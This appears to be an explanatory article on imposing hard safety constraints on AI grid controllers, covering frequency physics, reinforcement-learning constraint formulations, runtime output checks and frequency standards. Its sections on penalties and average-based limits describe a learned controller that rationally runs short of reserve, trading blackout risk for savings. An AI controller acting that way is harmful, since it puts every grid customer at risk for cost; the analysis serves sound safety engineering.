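# Hard safety constraints on AI controllers for power grids: frequency bounds, protected loads and deterministic load shedding

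## How a grid holds its frequency and where an AI controller acts

A power grid connects generators to consumers through lines that carry a shared alternating current. The grid's frequency is the number of cycles this current completes each second, nominally 50 in most of the world and 60 in North America. Operators keep the frequency very close to its nominal value because deviations can damage turbines and motors and cause protective devices to disconnect equipment. For decades, human operators and fixed formulas have done this work. More recently, researchers and a few grid companies have tried handing parts of it to a learned controller, a program whose decisions come from training on data or simulation instead of hand-written rules.

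An AI controller may run a grid more cheaply, or manage more solar panels and batteries than a person can follow. It may also propose an action that pushes the grid past a physical limit, which can make the grid collapse in seconds. Engineers therefore want to impose hard constraints, which are conditions the controlled system must never violate. Which conditions to set and how quickly they must be enforced depend first on the physics of frequency.

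### Why an imbalance shows up as frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so the power consumers draw has to be supplied at the same instant. When a million people put the kettle on, the spinning parts of the generators already running supply the extra power at once, before any message goes out to the power stations.

In a steam, gas or hydro station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor. The rotors of all such machines on one grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency. If consumers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy and the rotors slow down. They speed up when consumers draw less. A frequency meter plugged into any wall socket can therefore detect an imbalance between the whole grid's generation and demand, even when the cause is hundreds of kilometres away.

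A grid's inertia is the energy stored in its rotating machines, which slows any change in frequency. Engineers usually express it as an inertia constant, H, which is the stored energy divided by the machines' rated power, in seconds. A machine with H = 4 s stores enough kinetic energy to deliver its full rated output for four seconds with the steam shut off. Solar panels and batteries have no rotor and connect through inverters, which produce alternating current by fast electronic switching. They add no inertia unless someone programs the inverters to imitate it.

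The swing equation ties these quantities together. In its simplest form it reads:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2HS)

- df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second.
- f0 is the nominal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz.
- ΔP is generation minus demand, in gigawatts, and is negative when generation falls short.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds, averaged over the whole system.
- S is the total rated power of the generators connected, in gigawatts.

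The product HS is the stored energy. The 2 appears because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a rotor that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy. This form holds close to f0, and it leaves out the small help from motors that draw less power as they slow.

A 50 Hz system with S = 30 GW and H = 4 s stores 120 gigawatt-seconds in its rotors. If a fault disconnects 1.5 GW of generation, roughly one large nuclear unit, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, after 3.8 seconds it reaches 48.8 Hz, where relays in Great Britain start cutting off customers. The rotors have by then lost only about 5% of their stored energy, so the drop in speed causes trouble long before the energy runs out.

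If H is halved to 2 s, as might happen on a sunny noon when solar output has displaced half the rotating machines, the same fault makes the frequency fall at 0.63 Hz per second, and it reaches 48.8 Hz in 1.9 seconds. A control rule that is fast enough on a winter evening may therefore be too slow for the same fault on a spring afternoon.

### The layers of control

In practice several things do respond, and they differ mainly in speed.

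Inertia acts first, without any decision, and governors act next. A governor is a device on a single generator that measures the rotor's speed and opens the steam, gas or water valve as the speed drops. Its droop setting determines how strongly it reacts. At 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency (2.5 Hz) would bring in the machine's entire rated output. Suppose that, in the example above, machines rated at 6 GW in total have governors set to 5% droop and enough spare capacity. Supplying the missing 1.5 GW takes a quarter of their rating, so the frequency must fall by a quarter of 2.5 Hz, to about 49.4 Hz. Governors therefore halt the fall but leave the frequency low. Valves also take time to open. At 0.31 Hz per second, the frequency passes 49.4 Hz after two seconds, when a steam plant has barely begun to respond, so it dips well below that level before it recovers.

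Automatic generation control, or AGC, brings the frequency back to 50 Hz. A central computer measures the frequency and the power flowing to and from neighbouring grids, and works out how much generation is missing. Every few seconds it signals selected power stations to raise or lower their output. Over several minutes these stations take over from the governors, restoring the governors' reserve for the next fault.

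Dispatch is slower. Many operators run an optimisation program every five minutes that calculates the cheapest set of output levels that meets forecast demand without overloading lines. Other programs select which stations should start up a day ahead. Control room staff supervise all this and can also switch lines in and out or order a generator to change its output.

A protection relay is a local device that opens a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a preset value, usually within a fraction of a second. Most relays protect one line or one machine. Some carry out automatic load shedding, disconnecting customers at preset frequencies without a decision from a human or central computer.

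| Layer | Timescale | What a learned controller could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Nothing directly; dispatch decides how many rotors are turning |
| Protection relays | Fractions of a second | Nothing, if the relays are to remain an independent backstop |
| Governors and inverters | Under a second to about 30 seconds | Tune or replace the local response rule |
| AGC | A signal every few seconds, over minutes | Compute the raise and lower signals |
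| Dispatch and switching | Five minutes to a day ahead | Choose output levels, line switching and start-ups |

A trained neural network can compute an answer in milliseconds, which is fast enough for almost all of these layers. It is best suited to dispatch, because the problem is large and there is time to check the answer. However, mistakes in dispatch can go unnoticed. A program that minimises fuel cost will tend to switch off expensive gas stations when solar power is plentiful, and those stations supply inertia. The output levels it chooses may balance demand perfectly and still leave the grid with half as much time to respond to the next fault.

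### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most proposals to put a learned controller in charge of a grid use reinforcement learning. A program observes the state of the grid, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It repeats this many thousands of times and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The training takes place in a simulator because no operator would allow trial and error on a live grid. For frequency control, the reward might be the negative of fuel cost, minus a penalty for every hundredth of a hertz the frequency is away from 50 Hz. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and its designers can seldom explain why it chooses one action over another.

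Huang (2023), in a lecture on grid control, gives the goal as a policy that maximises the expected cumulative reward. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "expected", which means an average over everything that might happen. A policy that saves a little money on ten thousand days and blacks out a region on the next can have a better average than a cautious one, unless the penalty for a blackout is large enough and the simulator produces blackouts often enough for the program to learn from them. By contrast, *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on combining generative AI with operations research, describes grid operators as holding to conditions that must always be true: supply equals demand, lines and voltages stay within limits, and the system survives any credible single failure.

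*RL2Grid* (2025) is a benchmark that tests common reinforcement-learning methods on grid tasks with operators' own safety limits built in. Its designers included staff of the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. It lists hard physical constraints, uncertainty and goals that lie many steps ahead among the things existing methods handle badly.

### What operators use AI for in late 2026

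Nearly all the AI in grid operation today forecasts, sorts or recommends, and a person decides. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the operator that manages 90% of Texas's electric load, describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold. The other predicts the demand of large flexible consumers, at five-minute intervals for the next two hours and hourly intervals up to a week ahead. ERCOT was also building a tool to find faulty input data behind odd market prices, because some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The review mentions reinforcement learning only as a possibility, including for frequency and voltage control.

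Forecasts like these affect the breakers less directly than a controller does, but their errors can still do harm. ERCOT is considering machine learning to correct its predictions of inertia. If a correction put H at 4 s when it was actually 2 s, operators would expect to have 3.8 seconds in the example above but would have only 1.9.

Some tools even propose actions. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes GridOptions, which TenneT, the operator of the Dutch grid and much of the German one, has put in a control room. It checks for congestion (lines that will carry too much power) up to 24 hours ahead and recommends ways to relieve it, with evidence for and against each. The operator weighs these options, chooses one and carries it out. Dialogue Earth reports that AI on China's grid mostly assists decisions.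 The State Grid company in Jiaxing has an assistant called Qihang, and China Daily (2025) describes a dispatcher using it to deal with a tripped line. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US power industry, has demonstrated a program that answers plain-language questions about control-room alarms and another that runs grid studies after an engineer approves its plan of work.

A Japanese system comes closer to controlling equipment directly. The utility Chubu Electric Power Grid trained a model on a year of grid data to find good settings for generator voltages, transformers and other voltage equipment. Since May 2023 the model has produced these settings from live measurements. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) report in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with its help. This suggests that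 the model only advises operators, though applying its settings could be automated without much further work.

AI controllers also operate grid equipment directly, on a small scale. Xinhua reports a pilot in Xinchang County in eastern China where a reinforcement-learning agent acted by itself. On a hot June day, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards out of the local network. The agent stopped hydropower units and changed how five lines were running, which ended the reverse flow. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI-driven controller that coordinates inverters and batteries. The team first tested it with real inverters wired to a simulated grid, partly to see what happened when messages arrived late, and then at two small sites in Lubbock, Texas. At a site where voltage usually runs about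 5% high, voltage was closer to the target on a day with the controller on than on a day with it off. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because weather and demand also differ from day to day.

Neither trial put a program in charge of the frequency of a large grid. The Lubbock controller regulates voltage, a local quantity, and the Chinese agent managed flows on lines of 10 and 35 kilovolts, far below the voltages of a national network. An error in either trial would have stayed fairly local, whereas an error in frequency reaches every customer on the grid. Progress towards larger systems has been slow. In their 2024 study with the New England grid operator, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues still called the use of such controllers in actual operations underexplored.

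### Why advice and control get different treatment

The reason utilities give most readily is the harm an error can do. OATI, which sells software to grid operators, reports a remark by Renshaw of EPRI that 99% accuracy, a triumph in targeted marketing, is a catastrophic failure rate in power system operations. A dispatch program that runs every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so at 99% accuracy it would get about three wrong. AGC that sends a signal every four seconds makes 21,600 and would get 216 wrong. Most of these errors might be trivial, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

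An AI controller's decisions are also hard to explain, both before and after the event. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models whose reasoning engineers cannot follow, and says experts hesitate to trust them where reliability is crucial. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. New York's regulator, which ordered utilities in September 2026 to list every AI system they use, named opacity among its concerns, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

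Security rules add a practical obstacle. North American standards for protecting critical equipment limit ERCOT's use of the cloud computing that other industries use to run their models. Data that nobody previously treated as sensitive may also need new protection and backup once critical decisions depend on it.

The analyst firm Verdantix, in its market summary *AI In Grid Operations*, describes accountability in grid operations as something utilities cannot delegate. It finds that AI adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control. According to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in power grids because they are critical infrastructure.

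Better models may lower the error rate, and better records may resolve the complaint about reconstruction, but responsibility and the legal requirement for oversight would remain even if the models were excellent. Poor data, another of ERCOT's concerns, harms a forecast as much as a control signal, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

Human oversight, however, only works when the operator has time to act. Koster and colleagues observed TenneT's operators and found that forecasts grow more certain as an event approaches, while the time to act runs out. In their proposed design for unplanned outages in real time, the operator narrows the problem to one region and asks the AI for a plan in under five minutes. Five minutes is workable for many overloaded lines, which take minutes to overheat, but it is nearly eighty times as long as the 3.8 seconds in the frequency example. Nor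 can any operator approve 21,600 AGC signals a day, so a learned controller at the AGC layer would need an automatic check instead. *Assured autonomy* reaches the same conclusion about faster control in general and calls for decision rules that are "deterministic, certifiable, and constraint-preserving by construction".

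## What makes a constraint hard

To a grid engineer, a constraint is usually a limit the grid must respect at every moment. In safe reinforcement learning, a field that tries to keep learned controllers within limits, a constraint may apply only to the average over a day, or may be only a penalty subtracted from the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. For a power grid, four formulas are enough to distinguish a hard constraint from other things called constraints.

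### Four formulas

Below, s is the grid's state at a given step, a is the controller's action and r(s, a) is the reward. The violation function c(s, a) is zero while the grid is within its limits and positive when it is outside them. E is the average over all possible outcomes, P is probability, and Σ is the sum over the steps of a run.

A hard constraint reads:

c(s, a) = 0 at every step

The reward does not appear in it, so no saving can justify a violation.

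A penalty moves the violation into the reward:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a) − λ Σ c(s, a)]

Here λ is the penalty per unit of violation, which the designer sets in advance. The constraint is soft because a large enough gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

An expected-cost constraint keeps reward and violation apart, but limits only the average total violation, to an allowance d:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

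Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance.

A probabilistic constraint limits the chance that anything goes wrong during a run:

P[c(s, a) = 0 at every step] ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of runs must have no violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, uses this form and notes that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost.

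A controller can satisfy a limit on an average and still reach unsafe states. Suppose a rule limits the average deviation from 50 Hz over a day to 0.05 Hz. A day with 23 hours at exactly 50 Hz and one hour at 48.8 Hz satisfies it, although relays start disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "fatal flaw" of limits based on expectation.

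### What a penalty does with a rare disaster

A grid operator might pay some power stations to stand by as reserve. Running with less reserve saves €20,000 an hour but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, each hour, of a blackout. If the controller's designers have priced a blackout at €1 billion, the expected loss is €1 billion / 100,000, or €10,000 an hour, which is half the saving. A controller that maximises expected reward will therefore run with less reserve every hour. Over a year it saves €175 million, and the chance of a blackout is about 8%. The controller has not malfunctioned, because this is the best policy at the prices the designers chose.

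The break-even price for a blackout is €20,000 × 100,000, or €2 billion, and the controller keeps its reserve at any higher price. Setting the price at €5 billion or €50 billion therefore protects the reserve only if the estimated probability is right. Suppose the simulator leaves out one type of fault, such as two stations failing from a shared cause, and the estimated risk comes out at 1 in 10 million. The break-even price is then €200 billion, and even a price of €50 billion no longer protects the reserve.

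A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns about risk from what happens in training, so it can miss a rare event entirely. In 50,000 simulated hours, nearly six years of operation, there is a 61% chance that an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour never occurs. The controller then learns an expected penalty of zero for running short, however large the penalty is set. More simulation makes the sample larger but does not add faults the simulator cannot produce. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes how, under expected-cost limits, the signal that teaches a controller to avoid violations also becomes sparse as violations become rare.

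High penalties also cause problems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the controller may ignore the constraint if the penalty weight is too low, but becomes overly cautious and stops exploring if the weight is too high. Its policy may also hover around the limit and occasionally cross it.

A hard constraint avoids relying on the estimate because it applies to something a program can check. For example, a rule can require a controller to always hold at least 1.5 GW of reserve, the size of the largest unit, but a rule against ever having a blackout is unusable because no controller can guarantee it. Engineers still have to judge that losing the largest unit is the worst fault worth covering, and they may be wrong. But they make that judgement openly and in advance, and the controller cannot override it to save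 €20,000 an hour.

### Limits on the average

An expected-cost constraint spares the designer from choosing λ. The usual way to train for it uses Lagrange multipliers, which here means that λ changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average violation − d))

The step size η is small. The penalty weight rises automatically when the average violation is above the allowance and falls when it is below. Meanwhile, the program keeps improving its policy using the current weight.

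The best policy usually uses the whole allowance. If the rule in the reserve example permits one blackout per 200,000 hours and full reserve carries no risk, the most profitable policy that complies runs short of reserve half the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show the difference between limiting total damage and limiting expected damage. At each step a program can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the damage. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage may not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Average damage is then 5, but about a third of runs end with more than 5, and about one in fifteen with 15 or more.

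Setting d to zero makes the constraint hard in theory, because c is never negative and so can average zero only if there are no violations. In practice, training estimates the average from a finite sample, which may contain no violations even when the true average is above zero. With d = 0, the update above can never lower λ, which pushes the policy towards excessive caution. Most versions of the formula also discount later steps. With a typical factor of 0.99 per step and a decision every five minutes, a violation 24 hours from now counts about one-eighteenth as much as one now.

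Lagrange training does not guarantee that a policy will meet its constraints even on average. Yu and colleagues say it converges to a compliant policy only under strict mathematical assumptions, and Hao and colleagues describe it as unstable in practice.

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated transmission network with 54 generators and British demand data. Every half hour, the controller decided which generators to run and at what output. They compared training on cost alone with training that used Lagrange multipliers, then repeated the tests with line ratings cut to 85% and with demand 15% higher.

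| | Cost alone | With Lagrange multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Line overloads, normal conditions | 36% | 6% |
| Line overloads, reduced ratings | 49% | 16% |
| Line overloads, higher demand | 41% | 9% |
| Reserve shortfalls, normal conditions | 7% | 0% |

Lagrange training made the controller much safer and more than doubled the cost, yet the line limits remained soft. Reserve shortfalls also stayed at zero under both kinds of stress, but this doesn't guarantee that they can't occur. Pan and colleagues tested at most 250 simulated days per condition, and zero shortfalls in 250 days is compatible with a true rate of about one day in eighty.

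### Limits on the probability

Probabilistic constraints are closer to how engineers talk about reliability, but they mean little without a stated time period. If each of the 21,600 AGC signals in a day is safe with probability 99.99%, and errors are independent, only about 12% of days pass without a violation. For 99% of days to pass without one, the failure rate per signal must be below one in two million.

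*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that a high average probability of being safe at each step is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run. It also shows that tightening the limit by the right margin can preserve safety up to a chosen horizon.

A limit on the average can sometimes supply a limit on the probability, because the chance of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two forms. A controller whose true average is 0.01 violations a day therefore has no violations on at least 99% of days. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) gives a related bound for a single step. If a cost's average is held to 1% of its limit, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1%. Such bounds hold for any distribution of violations, but they require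 a large safety margin.

### Actions, states and feasibility

Some constraints apply to the controller's actions and others to what happens afterwards. A battery's power rating limits actions. If the controller requests 80 MW from a 50 MW battery, the inverter delivers 50 MW. The device can always enforce this limit because it only has to compare the command with its own rating.

A frequency limit constrains the grid's state, so whether it holds depends on the controller's action, the physics of the grid and anything else that goes wrong at the same time. Su and colleagues consider limits on actions straightforward, and call keeping the resulting states safe the primary challenge in training these controllers for power systems.

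A state constraint can hold only if some available action keeps the system inside the limit. A problem is feasible if at least one choice satisfies all its constraints. A grid state is feasible if some sequence of actions from that state keeps the grid within its limits from then on.

The 30 GW system of the previous section, with H = 4 s, illustrates the difference between safe and feasible. Suppose frequency must stay above 48.8 Hz. The grid is at 49.0 Hz and has just lost 1.5 GW, and its only reserve is a battery that delivers 1 GW after half a second. The grid is still within its limit. Frequency falls by 0.16 Hz before the battery responds, then keeps falling at 0.10 Hz per second because 0.5 GW is still missing. It passes 48.8 Hz less than a second after the fault, and no controller can prevent that. If the fault had struck at 50 Hz, frequency would still have passed the limit, about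 ten seconds later. A 1.5 GW battery would have stopped the fall from 50 Hz at 49.84 Hz. The outcome depended on the amount of reserve on the system, which was chosen well before the fault.

Hao and colleagues distinguish the safe set, which contains all states that satisfy every limit now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. A car that is metres from a wall but moving too fast to stop is in the safe set but not the feasible set. On a simulated braking task of this kind, their method stayed feasible from every state they tested. The other constrained methods either failed to do this or performed worse.

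A limit on a grid's state, such as its frequency, is more practical to enforce as a limit on earlier actions. A program can check "hold 1.5 GW of fast reserve" before it sends out a schedule, but by the time frequency reaches 49.0 Hz it may be too late. Feasibility can also fail when two hard rules conflict and every available action breaks one of them.

Someone also has to decide what the controller does when no action satisfies all the constraints. A conventional optimisation program can report that it found no solution. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control that draws on power-system research, points out that a neural network produces an output even for an impossible state, without any warning. Mathematical safety checks can also hide the problem. When the program cannot enforce safety, one design that Yu and colleagues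 describe permits a violation with a very large penalty, such as 10^12. The calculation then returns an answer even in an infeasible state, but the hard constraint becomes a soft one there. This is reasonable as long as the program also raises an alarm.

### Where the rule sits

The same rule gives different assurance depending on where engineers put it. In the table, the rule is to hold 1.5 GW of reserve.

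| Place | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Deducts money for each missing megawatt | A large enough saving, or an underestimated risk |
| Training procedure | Adjusts the deduction until the average shortfall meets a target | A situation that was rare or absent in training |
| Output check | Rejects any schedule with less than 1.5 GW | Wrong data, or a wrong model of the grid |
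| Separate device | Cannot see the schedule; disconnects customers if frequency falls too far | Wrong settings, or failure of the device |

A safety limit written into the reward or the training procedure shapes the policy during training, but nothing checks the controller's actions against that limit afterwards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) therefore argues for a separate check at runtime, so that the limits hold regardless of how good the learned policy is.

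A grid needs both checks on the controller's output and relays with their own frequency sensors. A check that uses the same wrong estimate of inertia as the controller will pass a schedule it should have stopped. A relay with its own sensor does not share that error, but it acts only after the frequency has fallen, and it works by disconnecting customers.

Constraints also differ in when they must hold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers chemical plants and similar processes, separates safety during training from safety after deployment. Such plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained methods mainly offer safety on average, and only after training. Violations in a grid simulator hurt nobody, so for grids safety after deployment matters most, unless the controller keeps learning once connected.

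### How much "safe" reinforcement learning is hard

Su and colleagues classify the constraints in 84 studies of safe reinforcement learning for power systems as soft in 43, hard in 40 and both in one. Hard constraints are more common in voltage control, where 12 of 17 studies use them. In stability control, where errors spread furthest, 9 of 16 studies use soft constraints, including four of the eight that deal with frequency. Su and colleagues count Lagrange training, the most common method in power systems, as soft.

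Even the figure of 40 is probably too high. Su and colleagues warn that methods with hard guarantees may still permit brief violations on a real grid if their model is inaccurate or relies on approximations. They consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for core dispatch because it may occasionally breach constraints. They also rule it out for protection relays because training cannot cover every fault and it may respond too late.

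A paper with "safe" in its title may therefore not use hard constraints. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) starts from hard constraints but finds that they restrict exploration too heavily. It replaces them with a weighted average of violations, which it adds to the operating objective as a penalty. This may well make training easier, but the resulting controller can trade safety for cost.

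*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* sensibly proposes that developers report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. A developer who claims a hard constraint should report every violation and the size of the worst one, because an average violation close to zero is only evidence that the constraint holds on average.

### The case for weaker constraints

Soft constraints suit many limits on a grid. Lines take time to overheat, so operators may tolerate a brief overload, and Su and colleagues say they may also tolerate brief violations of certain voltage limits. An electric-car driver would like a full battery by morning but can accept 95%. Jin recommends limits on expected cost for battery wear, carbon emissions and comfort, where a bad hour can be offset later.

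Strict limits can also be too expensive or impossible to meet. A rule that supply must meet demand in every conceivable case would require enough reserve to replace all the wind power at once. Jin argues this for grids with uncertain renewable output, where a workable schedule may exist only under a probabilistic limit.

Weaker constraints also require less knowledge of the grid. Most hard methods depend on an accurate grid model, whereas expected-cost training can work from measured violations alone. This kind of training has been used in real power stations. Su and colleagues describe DeepThermal, a controller for coal-fired plants that uses Lagrange multipliers and learned from one to two years of operating records. In tests lasting about an hour at four large plants in China, it improved combustion and raised efficiency by up to 0.52%.

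A more fundamental objection is that no constraint on a real machine holds with certainty. Breakers stick and sensors fail, so a constraint can hold with probability one only within a model. A constraint that testing shows to be 99.99% reliable may be worth more than one proved for a model that doesn't match the grid. This objection seems right for slow or local limits.

Limiting violations only on average is much less convincing for frequency, because a violation reaches every customer within seconds and hours of normal frequency before or after don't undo the harm. Yu and colleagues say frequency regulation has hard constraints and energy management has soft ones, with voltage control in between. Jin also puts grid frequency in the strictest category, where the limit must hold at every step with probability one.

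## Frequency bounds: bands, time limits and rate of change

Grid rules contain several possible values for a hard frequency limit. How long the frequency stays at a level and how fast it changes matter as much as the level itself. On European grids, for example, a generator can run indefinitely at 49.5 Hz but may be required to run for only 30 minutes at 48 Hz.

### Four kinds of level

In the normal band, frequency varies with demand and nobody needs to intervene. After a large fault, it may drop into an emergency band, where it can remain only briefly. Below that band, relays start disconnecting customers. At still lower frequencies, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the power shortage.

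The EU's system operation rules, published on EUR-Lex, set the first two bands for Europe. UK law retains the British values in *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) sets the frequencies at which load shedding starts. North America has four grids that each run at their own frequency: the East, the West, Texas and Quebec. NERC, which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, lists separate generator limits for each grid in *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators*.

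| Low-side level | Continental Europe | Great Britain | Eastern North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the normal band | 49.95 Hz | 49.8 Hz | Differs by grid |
| Lowest level to settle at after a fault | 49.8 Hz | 49.5 Hz | 59.3 Hz, after load shedding |
| Lowest momentary level after a fault | 49.2 Hz | 49.2 Hz | Differs by grid |
| Load shedding starts | 49.0 Hz | 48.8 Hz | Regional planners decide |
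| Generators may disconnect after a time limit | Below 49.0 Hz | Below 49.0 Hz | 59.5 Hz and below |
| Generators may disconnect at once | Below 47.5 Hz | Below 47.0 Hz | 57.8 Hz and below |

The normal band is a soft constraint, since EU rules allow frequency to be outside it for up to 15,000 minutes a year, about 3% of the time. The emergency band has time limits for recovery. In Great Britain, frequency should return to within 0.5 Hz of nominal in one minute and to within 0.2 Hz in fifteen minutes.

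North America has no single normal frequency band. The nearest equivalent in Texas is the governors' dead band, the frequency deviation to which a governor does not have to respond. An earlier version of the Texas standard, *Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region*, limited the dead band to 0.034 Hz for steam and hydro turbines with mechanical governors and 0.017 Hz for other generators.

### Why generators have time limits

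The longest blades of a steam turbine vibrate most strongly at certain natural frequencies. Manufacturers tune the blades so that these frequencies stay well away from the frequency of the steam pulses at normal speed. When grid frequency falls, the turbine slows with it, and the pulse frequency may move close enough to a natural frequency to make the blades shake. Each such period adds a little permanent metal fatigue, and a blade may eventually crack.

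NERC therefore recognises that a turbine can run off-frequency for only a limited total time over its life. If a turbine has used up that time, its owner can document this as an equipment limitation and set its relays to disconnect it sooner than the standard would otherwise permit. An old turbine may tolerate less off-frequency running than the published limits suggest.

Low frequency also slows the cooling fans on the generator's shaft and the motors that drive a station's pumps. The EU's rules for connecting generators, also on EUR-Lex, let maximum output fall with frequency. At the most lenient setting, a station may lose 10% of its capacity for each hertz below 49.5 Hz. Stations with a total capacity of 30 GW, all running at full output, could lose 3 GW by 48.5 Hz, twice the 1.5 GW fault in the earlier examples.

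For eastern North America, NERC gives the shortest time a generator's frequency protection must wait as a formula, for frequencies above 57.8 Hz and up to 59.5 Hz:

T(f) = 10^(1.7373f − 100.116) seconds

Each further drop of 0.1 Hz cuts the time by about a third. The western and Texan limits go down in steps.

| Frequency | East | West | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
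| 59.0 Hz | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 58.4 Hz | 22 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | 4 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 57.8 Hz | None | 7.5 seconds | 2 seconds |

These are minimum times, and a generator may stay connected for longer. They also reflect more than physics, so an engineer cannot copy a time limit from one grid to another, even after converting the frequency. For example, a turbine on a 60 Hz grid runs 3.3% slow at 58.0 Hz. The equivalent in Europe is 48.3 Hz, at which generators must be able to stay connected for at least 30 minutes.

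A controller should not count on being able to order a generator to stay connected once the generator's protection relay has operated. EU rules rank protection first among a generator's priorities, above frequency control.

### The curve in PRC-006-5

The standard for load shedding in North America, PRC-006-5, builds these time limits into a curve. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to simulate shortages of up to 25%, where the shortage is load minus generation, divided by load. They do this for the whole grid and for any island, a part that might separate and have to survive alone. With t as the number of seconds since the disturbance, the simulated frequency must satisfy:

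f(t) ≥ 58.0 Hz, for t up to 2

f(t) ≥ 57.83 + 0.575 log₁₀(t) Hz, for t from 2 to 60

This must hold for 60 seconds, or until frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. After 60 seconds the curve jumps to 59.3 Hz.

| Seconds | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.00 Hz |
| 5 | 58.23 Hz |
| 10 | 58.41 Hz |
| 30 | 58.68 Hz |
| 60 | 58.85 Hz |

A simulated frequency of 58.5 Hz is therefore acceptable after 10 seconds but not after 30.

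The standard contains a second curve, 0.2 Hz lower, and planners must model any sizeable generator that disconnects above it. Solving the eastern formula for f gives almost exactly this lower curve. Load shedding must therefore keep the frequency about 0.2 Hz above the level where eastern generators may start to disconnect. An upper limit of 61.8 Hz, which drops to 60.7 Hz after 30 seconds, guards against shedding too much load.

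A 25% shortage leaves very little time to act. Suppose a grid loses 10 GW of imports and must supply 40 GW of load from generators rated at 30 GW, all at full output. With H = 4 s, the swing equation shows that frequency falls at 60 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 30), or 2.5 Hz per second. If no relay acted, it would drop from 60 Hz to 58.0 Hz in 0.8 seconds, or in 0.4 seconds with H = 2 s.

Planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years. If a learned controller's dispatch lowers inertia below the lowest level they simulated, the shedding programme still formally complies, but the simulation no longer represents the grid.

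Quebec has an exception that allows frequency to settle as low as 59.0 Hz. In some simulated cases on its grid, a small shortage at peak demand left frequency stable between 59.0 and 59.3 Hz. According to NERC, enforcing a 59.3 Hz minimum would have meant frequent load shedding with no gain in reliability.

### Ride-through

A plant rides through a disturbance if it stays connected and continues to operate while frequency or voltage is abnormal. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved this definition and two new standards in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). Both standards took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Ianni's *Protection System Settings*. PRC-024-4 covers the relay settings of conventional generators and contains the time limits above. PRC-029-1 covers solar farms, batteries and most modern wind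 farms, which connect through inverters.

Inverters have no turbine blades to protect, so their limits are wider. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* requires them to run continuously between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. Outside that range, they must keep running for 299 seconds at frequencies down to 57.0 Hz or up to 61.8 Hz.

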